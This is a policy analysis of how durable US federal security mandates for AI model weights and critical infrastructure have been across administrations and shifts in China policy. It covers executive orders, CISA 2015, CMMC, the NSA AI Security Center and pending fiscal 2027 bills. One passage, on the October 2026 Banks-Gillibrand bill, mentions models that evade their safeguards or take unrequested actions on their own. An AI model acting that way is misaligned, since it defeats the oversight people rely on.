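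## Do security mandates outlast changes of government and of China policy?

A developer has to guard its weights for as long as they are worth stealing, so a security mandate does little good if the next president cancels it. Durability can mean that the text of a law stays in force, that officials carry it out, or that Congress and the agencies maintain or strengthen it when they revisit it. A law can be durable in one of these senses but not in others.

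The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which President Biden signed in March 2022, has survived a change of government but has not yet required any company to report an attack. It will make companies in fields such as energy, health care and defence report serious cyberattacks to the federal cybersecurity agency CISA within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24, but only once CISA publishes final rules. The agency missed a legal deadline in October 2025 and then a target of May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*. The government set a third date, September 2026, but gave no update on whether CISA would meet it.

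### Seven measures and what became of them

The table covers seven federal measures on the security of AI models, or of the companies and networks that hold valuable information.

| Measure | Legal form | Stated purpose | Date made | What happened | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on weights under Executive Order 14110 | Presidential order, using a defence production law | Safe and secure AI, including national defence | October 2023 | President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 | A new president who had promised to repeal it |
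| National security memorandum on AI | Presidential directive | Use AI for national security and protect it from foreign spies | October 2024 | Trump issued his own directive, NSPM-11, in June 2026 | A new president who wanted faster adoption |
| Export control on weights in the AI Diffusion Rule | Commerce Department regulation | Keep advanced AI from adversaries | January 2025 | The department announced its rescission in May 2025 | Objections to the chip limits in the same rule |
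| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | Statute with an expiry date | Help companies and the government share warnings | December 2015 | Lapsed twice; now runs to December 11, 2026 | The expiry date and a dispute in the Senate |
| Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) | Pentagon programme with backing in statute | Protect defence information held by contractors | Announced in 2019 | The Pentagon simplified it in 2021 and made it a contract condition in 2025 | The Pentagon's power as a buyer |
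| NSA's AI Security Center | NSA office, later written into statute | Defend AI systems from attack | September 2023; statute in December 2024 | Congress added to its law in December 2025 | It places no duties on companies |
| Cyber incident reporting act | Statute that needs regulations | Give officials early warning of attacks | March 2022 | In force, but without final rules by autumn 2026 | Very broad scope and missed deadlines |

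### Measures a president could cancel

Executive Order 14110 came closest to a federal requirement that every large developer protect its model weights. A company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the government who held the weights and how it secured them, both physically and against hackers. The order did not require the company to improve that security. The same section also required companies to report the results of safety tests. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reports in September 2024 but had not finalized it when Trump revoked the order on his first day in office.

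The AI Diffusion Rule is stronger evidence than the order against the idea that security measures last longer than safety measures. The order could have fallen because of its safety content, but the rule's main purpose was to keep powerful AI from foreign adversaries. Biden's Commerce Department issued it a week before he left office, and it required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to most countries. On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to start, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

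Most of the rule concerned chips. It limited how many advanced chips much of the world could buy, and Nvidia and several friendly governments objected. The Trump administration said the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries. These objections weren't mainly about weights, but the administration dropped the control on weights along with the rest of the rule. Sponsors who attach a weight-security measure to a larger bill similarly risk losing it because of opposition to other parts of the bill, even if few people object to the measure itself.

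The October 2024 memorandum directed national security agencies to adopt AI and to help protect American developers from foreign intelligence services. NSPM-11, issued in June 2026, directed them to buy new models faster. Agencies follow the current president's priorities, so a new directive can displace an old one even if it doesn't fully revoke it. A successor could also revoke Trump's Executive Order 14409 as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's.

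### A statute with an expiry date

A president cannot cancel an act of Congress by executive order, but an act can expire. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies legal protection when they voluntarily share signs of a cyberattack with one another or with the government. If intruders tried to copy a developer's model weights, the developer could send its competitors the intruders' network addresses with less fear of a lawsuit.

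Congress gave the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) a ten-year term. It expired briefly during the government shutdown of autumn 2025 (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*). Congress revived it but left a longer renewal out of the fiscal 2026 defence act, and CISA 2015 lapsed again on January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. Lawmakers then extended it to the end of September, and a temporary spending bill extended it again, to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

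The White House and industry have both asked for a lasting renewal of the act, so the lapses don't seem to reflect hostility to it. Thirty-five business associations wrote to congressional leaders on November 1 to support a House defence bill provision that would extend the act through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The obstacle in the Senate has been Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Homeland Security Committee, who insists that a long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

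When a law has an expiry date, its supporters have to win again each time, and one determined opponent in the right position can hold up the renewal. Opponents of a permanent law would need to pass a repeal. A sponsor who accepts an expiry date to win votes for a weight-security law should expect trouble renewing it, even if the law is popular. Short renewals also do some harm while the law is in force, because a company is less likely to build a system for sharing threat data, and train its lawyers to approve the transfers, if the legal protection may disappear in ten weeks.

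### The slow progress of contractor certification

CMMC is the best precedent for Section 1513, the 2025 provision on AI contractors, because it also makes security a condition of selling to the Pentagon. The Pentagon announced CMMC in 2019, when many contractors were failing to protect defence information as they had promised. The first version had five levels, with outside assessors checking that contractors met them. Small companies complained about the cost. In November 2021 the Biden administration cut the levels to three and allowed many contractors to assess themselves.

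The Pentagon published the programme's main rule in October 2024 and its contract rule in September 2025. The contract rule took effect that November, with a three-year phase-in. CMMC began under Trump, continued under Biden and became binding under Trump again. It is the only measure in the table that has lasted as a requirement for companies through two changes of president, though it has become less strict.

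CMMC also took more than six years to reach contracts. If the rules under Section 1513 took as long, they would reach contracts in 2032. The Pentagon can build on CMMC and may move much faster, but an AI company could still train several generations of models before the rules applied to it.

Congress is still adjusting the programme. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) compares the House and Senate defence bills and describes a proposal for grants to small businesses and new suppliers that seek certification. The grants would reduce their costs without lowering the standard, which would address the complaint that led the Pentagon to weaken the programme in 2021. Field also lists a proposed contract rule to stop government data from being disclosed without permission or used to train commercial models.

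The Pentagon also changes its AI suppliers. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies to run frontier AI on its classified networks. They included OpenAI, Google and SpaceX but not Anthropic, whose dispute with the department was still going on in October (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). A contract condition can last for decades but stop protecting a particular developer's weights when that developer's contract ends.

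### Framing or legal form?

Supporters of all seven measures used security arguments, so framing can't explain why some ended and others survived. Measuring the effect of framing would require comparing these measures with federal safety mandates of the same legal form, but Congress has never enacted a general safety mandate for frontier developers.

Legal form fits the outcomes better. The three presidential and departmental measures, which Congress had not specifically ordered, ended or were replaced by new instructions, while the four with a statute behind them were still in force in early December 2026. If legal form made no difference, this exact split would occur by chance once in 35 times. If the 2015 act counts as a failure because it lapsed twice, the probability that all three presidential and departmental measures would be among the failures by chance rises to four in 35, or about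 11 per cent.

Even these figures overstate the evidence. All three failures resulted from the same president taking office in January 2025, so they are not independent cases. His predecessor's orders would have been at risk whatever their subject. The seven measures are also well-known examples rather than a random sample, and a different selection could change the result.

Congress also tends to pass only what many of its members already accept. A statute may last because of that support, and the same policy might have lasted as an executive order with equal support from both parties. CMMC is a partial example, since the Pentagon designed most of the programme itself and Biden's officials revised it when they could have dropped much of it.

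The annual defence act is a useful way to pass a security measure, but Congress can strengthen or remove that measure in any later year's bill. According to Field, the fiscal 2027 defence bills would repeal dozens of earlier provisions and eliminate about 40 reporting requirements. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would also close several offices that Congress had written into law, including a unit meant to bring new technology into the intelligence agencies.

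The same bill would have the NSA draw on resources "provided under section 5.2 of Executive Order 14110", which Trump had revoked sixteen months earlier. The drafters probably reused old wording. But a research computing programme that began under that section outlasted the order, because researchers used it and the new administration saw no reason to stop it.

### What happens when relations with China improve?

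Much of the political support for weight security rests on rivalry with China, so it could weaken if relations between the two countries improve. The evidence since late 2025 is rough, but Trump could evidently support protection against theft while relaxing a different part of China policy. On December 8, 2025, he said he would let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers its H200, a more powerful chip than it could previously sell in China. Ten days later he signed the defence act that contained the NSA guidance and the contractor rules.

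Congress did not follow Trump on chip sales to China. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would let lawmakers block such sales. House leaders of both parties still backed chip restrictions that autumn, after Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in September. Axios reported that after the summit the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. In the same month, American agencies publicly accused China of extracting the capabilities of American models.

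The two governments can hold talks about accidents while their spies keep working against each other. The dialogue was also only about two months old in early December, so its effect on legislation may not have appeared yet. These months show that a modest improvement in relations does not quickly end support for weight security, but the effect of several years of friendlier relations remains unknown.

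A lasting improvement in relations with China would probably affect some measures much more than others. Sanctions are the most exposed because a president can lift them as part of a deal, as Bill Huizenga's bill on distillation would allow. US negotiators have much less reason to give up a rule requiring American companies to keep their model weights on guarded servers, since China has no legitimate complaint about it.

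A law's wording also affects whether it outlasts a change in China policy. Section 1513 and CMMC apply whoever the attacker is, so neither would need revising if China became friendly. Section 6601 refers to "nation-state adversaries" without naming any, and the NSA could shift its attention to another country. But enforcement may slow, even with the text unchanged, if it depends on officials who worry mainly about China. Outsiders might not notice the slowdown, especially if the guidance is classified.

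### What the fiscal 2027 bills would change

The Senate Intelligence Committee sent its bill to the full Senate in May 2026, and the House passed its fiscal 2027 defence bill in July. The table shows both bills' main proposals on these measures.

| Existing law or programme | Proposed change | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| NSA's AI Security Center | Give researchers a place to test models securely, and share threat intelligence with developers for three years | Senate intelligence bill |
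| Order to remove DeepSeek from intelligence systems (December 2025) | Cover products from any Chinese company on three government blacklists | Senate intelligence bill |
| Economic espionage law | Treat companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea as instruments of a foreign state | Senate intelligence bill |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | Extend through 2035 | House defence bill |

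The Senate committee's first two proposals build on laws from 2024 and 2025 to strengthen earlier work, but the committee would not make any of this work compulsory for developers. The centre would tell companies what it had learned from testing their models, to inform "voluntary vendor actions" against threats. The test-bed revives the committee's 2025 proposal. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) mentions no deadline for the NSA guidance that Section 6601 requires.

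The committee wrote that it had "repeatedly heard" of a gap in how the government engages AI companies about spying, and the pilot for sharing intelligence would address that gap. The NSA would remove sensitive details from its intelligence so that developers could use it. A developer could use the information only to detect, prevent or limit hostile foreign activity, and could not pass it to outsiders without permission. Anything the developer told the government in return would be exempt from public records laws.

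The pilot also shows how Congress can plan ahead for a decision on whether to continue a programme. Ninety days before the pilot ends, the NSA would have to report how many companies took part and whether Congress should change, extend or end it. That is more useful than an expiry date alone, but the lapses of the 2015 act suggest that a favourable report would not guarantee renewal.

The committee separately directed the FBI and the government's counterintelligence centre to offer AI companies briefings on foreign threats. It encouraged them to use existing channels that give companies legal protection when they share information. The 2015 act provides much of that protection. If it lapsed again on December 11, companies would have less reason to report suspected thefts just as the government began asking them to.

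Another section would require an intelligence assessment at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licenses an export of AI technology, a term that includes "any United States-origin model weights". This would do little to protect weights unless Commerce restored a general licence requirement like the one it dropped in May 2025, because exports that need no licence would not be assessed. The section would also require an assessment before the United States joined an AI agreement with any foreign government. If the dialogue with China produced an agreement, Congress and the president would first receive a written analysis of its risks, including past transfers of technology to China. This could delay the agreement by three months but would not give Congress a veto.

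The change to espionage law could make cases like Linwei Ding's easier to prosecute. Prosecutors would no longer have to show that a defendant intended to help the Chinese government. Under the committee's definition, intending to help a private company based in China would be enough. The committee wrote the section three months before the judge threw out Ding's espionage convictions, so it was not responding to that ruling, and Congress could not apply the change to Ding's past conduct. The new definition would also treat a crime as more serious if the buyer was based in one of four countries, including China. If relations with China improved greatly, lawmakers would have to decide whether to take it off the list.

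### The October bill on Pentagon suppliers

Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a tougher measure in October 2026. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would apply to companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million. Vincent reports that the Pentagon would have 180 days to write the rules. The companies would then have to describe their security measures, say who can access their model weights, and certify at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate.

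| What the company discovers | Deadline for telling the Pentagon |
|---|---|
| A national security incident, such as the theft of weights | 72 hours after discovery |
| A serious weakness in a model, or worrying behaviour by it | Seven days after finding that the problem is material |

Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to set security practices for its AI suppliers, while the new bill would make the largest ones report on their practices and failures. A company could comply with the reporting rules and still have poor security, but the Pentagon would be more likely to find out. Congress could use the two together, so that the reports provide evidence of whether suppliers meet the Section 1513 standards. The bill also calls for voluntary guidance.

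The bill also covers safety concerns beyond theft, although its title refers only to insiders and security. Companies would have to disclose cases in which a model had evaded its safeguards or taken unrequested actions on its own. Banks said that adversaries were working "to steal our most sensitive technology", while Gillibrand said that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". The two senators could support the same text for different reasons, as Todd Young and Mark Kelly had done a year earlier.

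Supporters of gradual extension hope for bills like this one, which would add a safety duty to an existing security rule. But it has only been introduced, and it would cover only Pentagon suppliers. Judging by its record with CMMC, the Pentagon might also miss the 180-day deadline by years. Field notes that the Senate defence bill restricts officials' travel until they meet certain objectives, and Congress could use the same method to get the AI rules written.

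### The end of the year and the new Congress

The annual defence bill had an unusually difficult year. The House passed it by only 216 votes to 212, according to Riley in *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law*. Senate Democrats blocked debate in July, and a motion to begin failed with 50 votes in favour and 46 against, MeriTalk reported. They objected to the bill's cost and to Trump's military action against Iran. Neither dispute concerned AI, but the bill also contained the renewal of the 2015 act, which would have failed with it.

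Staff from the two armed services committees began negotiating a compromise in September without waiting for a Senate vote. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, still described enactment as likely, though probably only after negotiators removed or changed some partisan House provisions. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, was unsure whether Trump would sign the result. By December 2, leaders were considering joining the defence bill to a government funding bill so that both would pass, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*.

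Several of the senators behind these measures will remain after the November elections because their seats were not on the ballot. Young and Kelly, who introduced the Senate version of the AI security playbook, won six-year terms in 2022, and Banks and Gillibrand won theirs in 2024. The House group behind H.R. 3919 will lose Raja Krishnamoorthi, who gave up his seat to run for the Senate. John Moolenaar, another sponsor of the bill, cannot remain chair of the China committee once Democrats control the House.

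The change of majority may help renew the 2015 act. Paul will lose his chair in January and much of his control over the committee that handles the renewal, but he can still slow the bill down, as any senator can. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, did not seek re-election, so someone else will have to lead the effort.

Democrats have promised close oversight of Pentagon contracting, according to Legal 500. They could ask whether the Pentagon delivered the Section 1513 progress report due in June, and when suppliers can expect the rules. That would test whether officials carry out a security law under congressional oversight. The elections did not change the president, so the earliest scheduled test of whether the 2025 provisions survive a new one is in January 2029.
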